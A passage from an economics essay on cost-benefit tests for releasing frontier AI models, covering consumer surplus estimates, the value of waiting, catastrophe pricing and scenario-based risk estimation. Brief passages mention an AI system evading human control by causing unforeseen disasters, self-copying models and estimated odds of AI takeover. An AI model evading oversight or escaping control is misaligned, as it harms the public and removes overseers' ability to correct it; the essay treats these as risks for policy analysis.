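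The test would easily miss a minority of users who care a great deal about which model they use, and that minority may get most of the value. A biologist or programmer whose work the newest model can only just handle could lose nearly all the benefit by going back to the previous one. A survey of 1,908 yes-or-no answers, with the offers spread over seven prices, is too small to measure how much such users would lose.

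Trials that compare better and worse models are more informative, but they are rare. The International Center for Law & Economics describes one from 2024, in which the economist Ali Merali gave 300 professional translators models of different strengths. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time per task by 12.3% and slightly improved quality. This gain is worth having, but it is much smaller than the 40% of writing time that ChatGPT saved in an earlier trial comparing people with and without it. The two trials involved different tasks, so the comparison is only a rough sign that having some model matters more than having a better one.

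#### Paying for early access

People who go without the newest model also don't have to wait long for similar performance at a lower price. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which means it halves in a little over three months. In one of the paper's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

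Suppose a frontier model can complete a legal task for $13, and the work is worth $20 to a small law firm. The firm gains $7 each time it uses the model. If the price falls at Epoch AI's rate, a result of the same quality costs $3.60 after six months and $1 after a year, so the firm's gain rises to $16.40 and then to $19. Users get most of their surplus after a capability has become cheap, and by then several companies usually offer it. The first model to offer the capability deserves credit mainly for the gains in the early months, when few people can afford to use it.

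How fast costs fall depends partly on what developers release. Developers often train cheap models on the outputs of expensive ones, and competition pushes prices down. If one developer withheld one model, costs would probably fall almost as fast, but they would fall more slowly if every developer stopped releasing models at once. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times as efficient each year, so much of Epoch AI's figure must come from other sources, such as cheaper chips and lower prices.

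Some benefits are also worth far more if they come early. If a model helped doctors find a treatment six months sooner, the treatment could save patients who would otherwise have died in that time. Epoch AI's figure describes how fast a known capability gets cheaper, so it can't be used to predict how useful a new one will be.

### From $183 billion to one model in one year

The table starts from the July 2026 total to estimate the first-year benefit of one hypothetical frontier model. The starting figure is measured, and the other three are assumptions chosen to fit the evidence on switching and on how quickly capabilities spread.

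| Step | Figure | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of US consumers from all chatbots | $183bn a year | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | $183bn |
| Share of that surplus that goes to this model's users | 30% | Assumption | $54.9bn |
| Part of their surplus they would lose with the next best model | 10% | Assumption | $5.5bn a year |
| Time before an equivalent model is available | 6 months | Assumption | $2.7bn |

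On these assumptions, one model adds $2.7 billion, or 1.5% of the total. The result is very sensitive to the three guesses, and values that are not absurd give results that differ by a factor of 50. With a 20% share, a 5% loss from switching and an equivalent model available after three months, it would be under $0.5 billion. With a 50% share, a 25% loss and an equivalent available after a year, it would be about $23 billion.

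Adding gains at work would raise the figure. If AI has added $150 billion a year to US output, as Furman's estimate implies, and the same 1.5% belongs to one model, the model adds another $2.3 billion, some of which is already included in the survey figure. The total still leaves out users abroad and the developer's profit, although some of that profit would only be money taken from rivals. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds 8.3% to GDP in 2030, which is about $2.5 trillion at the economy's present size, and one model's 1.5% share would be about $37 billion.

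If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, as assumed earlier, a benefit of $2.7 billion would balance an added risk of about 1 in 3,600 over the year. The low estimate of the benefit would balance a risk of 1 in 22,000, and the high estimate a risk of 1 in 440. If a developer weighed the whole $183 billion against the risk from its own model alone, it could appear to justify a chance of catastrophe of nearly 1 in 50.

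The second assumption, the loss from switching, would be the easiest to replace with evidence. Researchers could offer people money to give up one named model for a month while keeping all the others, and pay those who accept. Companies routinely test small design changes by showing them to only some customers. A developer could similarly give some customers its new model before general release, leave others with the old one, and compare the work they finish, much as Merali did with the translators.

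## How to count applications that nobody has found yet

The estimate of $2.7 billion for one model covers only the uses that people had already found for chatbots. A developer could fairly object that it leaves out the main benefit, which is whatever people will invent with the new model. That benefit could be many times larger than any measured in a survey, but it is also easy to exaggerate.

### Why the value comes from other people's inventions

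The standard account of general-purpose technologies is Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995). Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Many industries can use such a technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and it makes those industries' own research more productive. Early valuations fail because of this effect on research. A cheap electric motor lowers a factory's costs, but it also makes the washing machine worth inventing.

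Hearing aids were among the first products to use transistors, in the early 1950s. An official who valued the transistor by the market for hearing aids would have badly underestimated it. Better data on hearing aids wouldn't have helped, because the official would have had to predict the work of engineers who were still at school.

Basic research is even harder to value in advance. Jones and Summers (2022) point out in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* that Uber depends on satellite navigation, which depends on Einstein's general relativity. Studies of heat-loving bacteria in Yellowstone National Park led to the gene-copying method that the biotechnology industry relies on.

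A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a frontier model has to pay for software, trials and staff training, so the model's developer can't claim the tool's whole value as a benefit of the model. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, the developer and the people who build on its technology each benefit from the other's work without paying for all of it. Both therefore tend to invest too little, and the developer's early sales understate what the technology could be worth.

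### Two estimates from the past

One way around the problem is to compare what past innovations turned out to be worth with what their inventors earned. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that almost all the rest went to consumers. At that rate, each dollar of extra profit from an innovation corresponds to about $45 of total benefits. A developer that made $4 billion from a new model could claim that the model was worth about $180 billion.

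Benjamin Jones (no relation to Charles Jones) and Lawrence Summers start from the cost of research instead. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but it reaches every later level of productivity a year late. The ratio of benefits to costs is

(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person that research brings, r is the discount rate, and x/y is research spending as a share of GDP. For the United States, growth is 1.8%, research spending is 2.7% of GDP, and Jones and Summers use a discount rate of 5%. The result is 0.36/0.027, so a dollar of research brings about $13.30 in benefits.

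That calculation attributes all growth in income per person to research and treats the benefits as immediate. If the benefits took 20 years to arrive, the return would fall to $4.90. If companies also had to buy new equipment to use the ideas, it would fall to between $4 and $5.30, depending on how much equipment they needed. Counting longer lives and better products, which GDP largely misses, would raise the return. Jones and Summers give about $5 as a conservative estimate and think $10 or even $20 is reasonable.

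These returns imply that a model could be very valuable if it made researchers even slightly more productive. In a $30 trillion economy, a year's research costs about $810 billion and, at $5 of benefit per dollar spent, produces about $4 trillion in benefits. If a new model raised the output of American research for a year by 1% over what researchers would have achieved using other models, the gain would be about $40 billion, 15 times the estimate from the survey of chatbot users. That gain would offset an added 1-in-250 risk of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion.

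The 1% figure is invented, and a developer that claimed 3% instead could justify three times the risk. Nobody has yet measured how much one more model adds to a country's research.

### Why past averages may mislead

An average over past research includes many failures, which is one of its strengths. Jones and Summers warn that case studies tend to "pick winners", and anyone who compares AI with electricity also picks a winner. Some useful inventions turned out to be very harmful. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented the lead additive that made car engines run smoothly and the refrigerant Freon. The additive poisoned people, Freon helped damage the ozone layer, and governments eventually banned both.

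GDP growth already reflects any harm that lowers output, so the Jones and Summers estimate subtracts some of the damage from past technologies. But their data comes only from a world that has survived its inventions, so the estimate can't include a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. It therefore offers little reassurance about a technology that might cause one.

A regulator also needs to know how much the next model adds, which an average over all research doesn't measure. Jones and Summers think the return on additional research is probably high too, partly because investors are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. They also list reasons why companies may spend too much, including duplicated research and profits taken from rivals. Both are likely when several developers train similar models within months of each other. Nordhaus's ratio has the same weakness, since a developer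 can profit by winning a competitor's customers without bringing society benefits worth 45 times that profit.

As with existing uses, the only benefit to count is that a new model lets people make later inventions sooner, since they could eventually make most of them with its successor or a rival's model.

### What waiting is worth

People will learn more about a model's uses and dangers, so a regulator can sometimes do better by postponing a decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) works out the value of waiting, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. All three economists had in mind choices such as whether to develop a wilderness. A government can put off flooding a valley for a year and still flood it later, but it can't undo the flooding.

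Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, it matters when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more before acting.

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's weights, a step it can't undo. The release has an 80% chance of a net gain of 10 units and a 20% chance of a net loss of 30 units.

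Release now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

The model passes a net-benefit test. But suppose a year of testing would show which case is true, and the delay would reduce the gain from 10 to 9. The developer would then release the model only if the results were good.

Wait a year: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2

Waiting is worth more than three times as much as releasing now. Releasing now can therefore pass a net-benefit test, because it is better than never releasing the model, even when waiting would be better.

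Waiting is better only because of what the developer learns. If the developer waited a year and learned nothing, release would be worth 1.2, less than it's worth today. The tests don't have to be very good, though. If they caught the bad case half the time and never raised a false alarm, waiting would still be worth 4.2. Waiting would beat immediate release if they caught it more than about 13% of the time.

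The benefits lost during the year's delay matter too. Some of these losses may be as irreversible as the harm, since patients who die while waiting for a treatment can't use it later. If the delay lost more than 7.5 of the 10 units, the developer should release the model at once, even though the tests would be perfect.

#### When only use can provide the answer

The example assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone uses the model. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption about development, and called it "independent learning". If people can learn about a model only by using it, delaying its use for a year gives them no new information.

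A trial with a limited number of users may then be the best choice. The table adds two trials to the earlier options. In each, a tenth of the users get the model for a year, everyone learns the truth by the end, and the developer can withdraw the model if the results are bad.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 2 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 1.2 |
| Wait a year, with tests that catch the bad case half the time | 4.2 |
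| Wait a year and learn the truth | 7.2 |
| Trial with a tenth of users, causing a tenth of the harm | 6.7 |
| Trial with a tenth of users, causing all of the harm | 1.3 |

If fewer users means less harm, the trial is nearly as good as perfect testing. This would be true of harms like the effect of chatbots on schoolwork, where a few classrooms can reveal a problem before it reaches every school. But if the danger is that one user makes a pathogen, a small trial could cause the whole catastrophe, and the trial is worth less than full release.

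### Why a more promising technology may deserve more patience

Societies usually learn about a new technology's dangers gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how quickly a society should adopt a technology in that situation. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. After that, it does damage every year in every industry that uses it, and some of those industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

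In the version they use for their numerical example, an industry should adopt the new technology once

N − O > μλη · [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the industry's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is what it gains this year by switching. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if one is coming, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The square brackets contain the cost of being stuck with the new technology, added up over all future years. That cost is the old output the industry gives up, plus any damage beyond the value of the new output. δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

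Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and damage of one to five times output. They also assume that half of the industries using the new technology would be unable to switch back. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the best policy is to phase it in across all industries over about 40 years. Their formula implies that the first industry should switch after about 18 years and half should have switched by year 35. The rest should follow within roughly eight years, by which time the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen to about 3%.

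If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. A technology that improves faster can do more damage if it goes wrong. And when most of its value lies in the distant future, a short delay loses relatively little of it. With a discount rate of 4%, one year's output is 1.4% of the technology's total future value in the slower case and 0.2% in the faster case.

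The promise of undiscovered applications makes the technology more valuable, but it can also make a careful delay more worthwhile. Developers often argue for early release by saying that today's uses are trivial compared with what people will invent over the coming decades. If that's true, most of the benefits will still be available after the delay.

The 40- and 60-year figures are much less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start out equally productive, so nothing is lost by waiting at first. If the new one were 25% more productive from the outset, the industries where it could do the least damage should start using it immediately. In the slower case, the industries where it could do the most damage should still wait at first, however productive it was. The model also covers the spread of a technology through a whole economy,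 so it can't be used to argue for a 40-year delay to one release, which may be obsolete within a year.

How quickly a technology should be adopted depends heavily on whether the damage it can do grows as it improves. In an online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume instead that the damage is fixed. Adoption is then much quicker, and a faster-growing technology should be adopted earlier. They argue that growing damage better fits many of the feared harms from AI, since a more capable model can write more convincing disinformation or carry out a worse cyberattack.

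They also assume that society learns at the same rate however many industries use the technology. They consider this reasonable because people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, but acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or add to the risk. They say that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse, and that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the right numbers.

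Companies in the economic model adopt the technology too early without regulation, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. One remedy is to let low-risk industries use it freely and keep it out of high-risk ones until a set date. That's difficult with a frontier AI model unless the developer can control access, because an advertising agency and a power company can use the same one.

### An assessment of dangerous virus research

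The nearest precedent for weighing undiscovered benefits against a possible catastrophe is gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Supporters hope it will lead to better vaccines and earlier warnings of pandemics, while critics fear it will cause a pandemic. In October 2014, the US government paused federal funding for such work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to the minutes of its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2016). The pause gave officials time to learn before making a choice they might not be able to reverse.

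According to a draft report by NSABB, the National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, and commissioned a separate ethical analysis. Casagrande (2016) presented the results of Gryphon's eight-month study in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. The study had three parts, each with its own method. Gryphon quantified the risk of laboratory accidents and partly quantified the risk of theft or deliberate misuse. It assessed the benefits separately and largely in words, asking what the research could contribute and whether safer methods could do the same.

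Some of the evidence came from Gryphon's interviews with 86 people, including scientists who worked on these viruses, researchers in other fields, and representatives of government and industry (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016, *Additional Interview Data*). Scientists in the field were probably the best judges of what the work might discover, but some of them depended on it for their careers. An AI regulator who asked developers about future applications would face the same problem.

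These methods produced no single figure for net benefit, because nobody can subtract an expected number of infections from a description of how a vaccine might improve. Putting numbers on the risks but only describing the benefits could also bias a decision in either direction. Some officials would trust the risk estimates more because they came with numbers, while others might let a hopeful description of benefits outweigh any number.

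Gryphon also measured only how much risk the modified viruses added to research on natural strains. Such a comparison can show that a modified virus is ten times as dangerous as a natural one, but not whether either is likely to cause a pandemic. The result also depends on which natural strain the researchers choose. A month after presenting the results, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic virus for comparison in a talk about gaps in the data. A modified strain would seem to add much less danger when compared with that virus, which killed tens of millions of people, than when compared with ordinary seasonal flu.

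Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that outsiders had less than a month to comment on Gryphon's thousand-page report. Klotz's *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015) therefore examines only the chapter on accidents, working largely from Gryphon's own numbers. The advisory board's questions for discussion, listed in NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016), were broader. They included whether Gryphon's assumptions were sound and whether it had overstated or understated particular risks or benefits.

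The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the most dangerous projects one at a time. A single project is easier to judge than the whole field because a proposed experiment has a stated purpose, which a frontier model lacks.

### Counting the harms that nobody has found

A regulator who allows for undiscovered benefits also has to allow for undiscovered harms. If a developer adds $40 billion in benefits from inventions that nobody has thought of, it can't count only the dangers in its own risk report.

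In 2026, similar abilities produced surprises of both kinds. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. This was a major result, but it also removed the basis for many proofs that other problems were hard, because those proofs had assumed the hypothesis was true, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

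On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so skill at mathematics turned out to be a security risk. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They kept their methods secret and moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

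Whether such a discovery is a benefit or a harm depends largely on when somebody makes it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so its designers could withdraw it before it protected anything important. The same kind of discovery is far more dangerous when the cryptography is already in use around the world, but it could still do good if defenders replace the old systems before attackers learn to break them.

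Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses announced in December had always existed, so the models didn't create them. Somebody else might have found them later, and two companies finding them separately suggests that others could. The harm that one model adds is therefore the time it takes away from defenders, just as its benefit is the time it saves inventors. A developer that claims credit for a cancer drug arriving six months sooner should also accept responsibility for an attack arriving six months sooner.

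The December findings also support the case for waiting. Researchers learned about a serious danger by testing models that the public didn't have, as Arrow and Fisher's argument requires. If the companies had released those models first, some users might have found the weaknesses before defenders began to prepare. Delay doesn't have to sacrifice every benefit either, because OpenAI published the mathematical results without releasing the model.

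A regulator shouldn't assume that unknown benefits and harms cancel out. Most people look for useful things to do with a model, so there will probably be more good surprises than bad ones. But the bad ones may arrive faster. Jones and Summers cite an estimate that academic research takes about 20 years to raise productivity in the industries that use it, whereas a criminal could use a new way to break a cipher the day it is found. Some harms are also permanent, while people who miss an invention this year can usually still make it next year.

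Checking surprising results also takes time. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify the attack on a weakened version of HAWK by running the code for a few hours. A subtler attack, such as the one Anthropic found on a reduced version of the AES cipher, is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts may still have to check that the theorem states what people think it does.

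Developers could collect better evidence by publishing a list of expected uses and harms before each release and recording a year later what the list had missed. After several models, a regulator would have some idea of how often developers overlook benefits and how often they overlook dangers. The regulator would also have to estimate how much each omission mattered, since 372 mathematics problems may matter less than one flaw in the world's cryptography.

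## How to compare a chance of catastrophe with benefits to other people

Most of a frontier model's benefits are things like saved time, better software and earlier discoveries, while the worst it could do is kill a great many people. To compare them, a regulator needs a common unit, and governments usually choose money. Money works well enough for deciding whether to install a crash barrier, but it is much less reliable for a catastrophe. A total in dollars can also hide that some people get the benefits while others bear the risk.

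### Putting a price on a small risk of death

American agencies convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation bases on how much extra people would be willing to pay for greater safety. The current figure is $14.2 million, according to the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for changes in prices and incomes.

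Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million. This figure is based on small risks, so it doesn't show what price any of them would put on certain death.

If each death is valued at $13 million, close to the official value for 2023, ten million deaths amount to a loss of $130 trillion. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of such a catastrophe is an expected harm of $13 billion a year, and a 1-in-1,000 chance is $130 billion. The $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier examples corresponds to only about 770,000 deaths. If a model's first-year benefit is $2.7 billion, it could justify adding at most about a 1-in-48,000 chance of ten million deaths.

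Using the official $14.2 million instead would raise the expected harm by 9%, a small change given that the probability could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### Where the price stops working

If a catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening this year and would kill ten million of the world's eight billion people, the average person's risk of dying in it is 1 in 8 million. At $13 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth about $1.60 to each person. This figure is at least meaningful, because people accept risks of this size all the time.

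A $13 million value of a statistical life loses its meaning when each person's risk is large. It implies that someone should pay $1.3 million to avoid a 1-in-10 chance of death, but most people don't have $1.3 million, and hardly anyone would accept certain death for $13 million. A regulator therefore can't use it to price a 10% chance of human extinction.

The method also gives ten million deaths in one disaster the same value as ten million separate road deaths. Somebody who pays $130 for a safer car assumes there will still be hospitals, shops and a government next year. A disaster on that scale could damage all of them and cause further deaths, so $130 trillion may be too low, even though it is roughly what the world produces in a year.

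Another problem is that the value placed on a life depends on income. The US figure has risen from $9.1 million in 2012, partly because Americans have become richer and can pay more for safety. If a regulator applied the same reasoning across countries, it might value a life at only $1.3 million in a country with a tenth of American income. A model could then be ten times as likely to cause deaths there before it failed the test. Using the American figure everywhere avoids that result, but the method is supposed to be based on what people would actually pay, and people in poorer countries would pay less.

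### When the worst cases dominate the total

A single figure such as ten million deaths also doesn't show how widely catastrophes can vary in size. The table shows two invented risks with the same chance of killing 10,000 people. A catastrophe with ten times as many deaths is 100 times less likely under one risk, but only five times less likely under the other.

| Deaths | Thin tail: yearly chance | Expected deaths | Fat tail: yearly chance | Expected deaths |
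|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 500 | 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 in 2,500 | 400 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 1 in 12,500 | 800 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 | 1 in 62,500 | 1,600 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001 | 1 in 312,500 | 3,200 |
| Total | | 111 | | 6,300 |

With the thin tail, an analyst can ignore events that kill more than a million people and still get almost the right answer, but with the fat tail, ignoring them leaves out 5,600 of the 6,300 expected deaths. Just over half of that total comes from the largest and rarest event, which is also the one people know least about.

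In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason to expect fat tails when a danger is poorly understood. Analysts have to estimate how a system behaves as well as what will happen to it. Weitzman argued that the uncertainty left after they learn from the evidence makes extreme outcomes more likely than a model with fixed settings would suggest.

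Uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary can greatly raise the estimated chance of an extreme one. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (the standard deviation measures how widely outcomes spread around the average). The chance of an outcome at least 5 units worse than average is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is really 2, the chance of such an outcome rises to about 1 in 1,600.

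According to Weitzman's Dismal Theorem, as Nordhaus (2010) summarizes it, society's expected loss from rare disasters can be indefinitely large, in which case economists can't use standard cost-benefit analysis. Nordhaus replied that this happens only "under limited conditions", which concern the kind of uncertainty and how strongly people dislike risk.

The expected harm is infinite only if the probability of worse disasters falls slowly enough (a "fat tail") and the harm they do grows without limit. In one common economic formula, losing 99% of consumption does 11 times as much harm as losing 90%, and the harm grows towards infinity as consumption approaches zero. If the 99% loss is a fifth as likely as the 90% loss, it adds more to the expected harm, and a 99.9% loss that is a fifth as likely again adds even more. But if there is a limit to how bad a disaster can be, the expected harm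 is finite.

If each death is valued at $13 million, the deaths of all eight billion people would cost $104,000 trillion, which is huge but finite. Nordhaus's reply therefore makes the calculation possible in principle. It doesn't help a regulator much in practice, because no existing test can distinguish a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance. The expected harm would be $104 billion a year in the first case, which is more than the estimated benefits of almost any single model, and about $0.1 billion a year in the second, which is less than the estimated benefits of almost all of them.

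Weitzman (2011) wrote of being "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details, and the basic idea is the useful part for AI. A regulator should ask how much of the expected harm comes from the worst cases, and whether a different guess about those cases would change the decision. If refusing a model could also lead to disaster, for example because the model would have helped to stop a pandemic, the regulator should ask the same questions about that risk.

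### Where the probabilities could come from

EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses. Nobody has records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose using invented scenarios to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not happened. They divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An agency would write a detailed account of one imagined catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI system to help design a nerve agent and exposing 5,000 passengers on the New York subway to it. Underwriters, who price insurance, would then estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. The agency would add the result to its estimates for events that have happened, publish everything, and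 move on to the next scenario.

For each kind of event, let λ be its yearly frequency and ξ its average cost. The expected yearly loss from the events that people know about is

sum of λ × ξ over all observed and imagined events

An analyst who relies on history has only some probability, π, of thinking of an event that has never happened. If the event has a yearly chance λ and would cause a loss ξ, the analyst will underestimate the expected yearly loss by an average of (1 − π)λξ. For example, a scenario with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance and a cost of $1 trillion adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would leave out an average of $0.8 billion.

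In this scheme, the scenarios are written by one group of people, and underwriters estimate the probabilities. A writer wants a gripping disaster, while an underwriter can read it sceptically and conclude that it will almost certainly never happen. This separation could reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. But the mathematical model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, and that they correct an exaggerated story more the more extreme it is. No one has tested these assumptions for AI, and experienced underwriters could all be wrong in the same direction about a technology that none of them has insured before.

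Detailed scenarios create another difficulty. A bomb on one street corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, but a regulator wants to know the chance of any similar attack. Underwriters would have to estimate the probability of the whole category without counting overlapping scenarios twice. Psychologists have also found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely.

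Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that treating disasters as independent is unrealistic, because one attack can inspire the next and a failed power grid can bring down hospitals and banks. They add that an AI system trying to evade human control might deliberately choose something nobody had written a scenario about. They also point out that their method doesn't estimate a model's net benefits, though a regulator could use its results for that.

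#### Borrowing from terrorism insurance

Part of this system already exists for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes a US Treasury programme that grew out of the September 11 attacks. Each year, the Treasury writes a scenario and asks insurers how much they would lose. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. A scenario involving nuclear power plants produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

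The three propose a similar exercise for AI. They argue that terrorism insurance looked hopeless in the autumn of 2001, but that American businesses can now buy it throughout the country. The existing programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version would be worth that much even if it only showed the government which hospitals or payment systems to protect first.

The exercise would supply only half of what a justification test needs, because the Treasury asks insurers for losses (ξ) but not probabilities (λ). The losses also include only what insurers would pay, which can be far less than the harm to society. In a scenario with a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, the Treasury told insurers to assume that their losses on injured workers were limited to medical expenses. A regulator who valued each life at $13 million would calculate a much larger total for the same explosion.

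The scenarios are also local. Damage from a car bomb in Atlanta doesn't spread to Chicago, but a pathogen could, and an AI disaster in one industry could cause disasters in others. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this makes AI harder for insurers, but think they could reuse much of what they know about ordinary cyberattacks and epidemics.

Investors could supply the missing probabilities. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which pay a high yield but lose value if a specified disaster occurs. If investors demanded an extra 2% a year on a bond that a disaster would wipe out, they would presumably put the annual chance of that disaster at 2% or less, since part of the extra yield is their reward for taking the risk. This could work for a cyberattack costing $5 billion but, like insurance, would not work for human extinction.

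### When a small guess decides the verdict

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if developers published the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, there would be perhaps 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-protected closed models had that ability. He still judged that the benefits of publishing the weights probably outweighed the harms.

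The estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year is based mainly on pandemics. Covid-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought that open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic that severe by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year. The rest has to come from a larger increase or from worse pandemics in the fat tail. Greenblatt stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and depended heavily on how many reasonably competent people would attempt an attack.

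Greenblatt valued a life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubted that the models' ordinary benefits would be that large. At $13 million a life, the damage would be $1.3 trillion a year. On those figures, the models fail a net-benefit test by a wide margin.

An indirect benefit changes the verdict. Researchers outside AI companies can freely study and modify open models, which may help them find ways to keep later, far more powerful systems under control. Open models also let the public see what AI can do. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover and expected AI to kill about 20% of humanity, averaged over the possible outcomes. That amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, which is far more than even 100,000 deaths a year.

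If a year of open release lowered the 20% figure by 0.00125 percentage points, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused. No experiment could detect a change that small. Open models could also raise the risk of a takeover, as Greenblatt acknowledged, by helping outsiders make AI more capable. If that effect exceeded the benefit to safety research by 0.00125 points, open release would cause another 100,000 deaths a year. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how open release changes the risk of a takeover, and whether it raises or lowers that risk is uncertain.

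Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely would draw a different conclusion from the same evidence about bioweapons. So would someone who expects governments and companies to handle the later risks well. Greenblatt said accepting this tradeoff probably wouldn't make sense in that case. The benefits would also shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Such access is probably the best answer to the argument, since it would provide much of the research benefit without giving terrorists the same tools.

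Greenblatt drew cautious conclusions and did not campaign for release, because the deaths would be a great harm and the benefit was uncertain. Models that could greatly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and survive without human help, would probably be too dangerous to publish. A developer that used the argument more confidently could justify almost anything, because a tiny claimed reduction in extinction risk outweighs any ordinary disaster. A regulator could reasonably give such a claim no weight unless the developer could show that the risk would fall, even if not by how much, and that no safer method would achieve the same reduction.

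### Gains that could compensate the losers but don't

Even a correct total doesn't show who gains and who loses. The usual economic defence of adding everyone's gains and losses together is the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation.

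Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year to one billion users and nothing to the other seven billion people. It also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing ten million randomly chosen people.

| | Users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1 billion | 7 billion |
| Benefits | $20bn | $0 |
| Expected harm | $1.6bn | $11.4bn |
| Net result | $18.4bn better off | $11.4bn worse off |

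The model passes the cost-benefit test by $7 billion, although seven out of eight people are worse off. Its users could pay each non-user $1.60 a year for bearing the risk and still be better off. Without those payments, non-users take on a risk only for other people's benefit. Nobody can compensate the dead, so the payments would have to come before a catastrophe.

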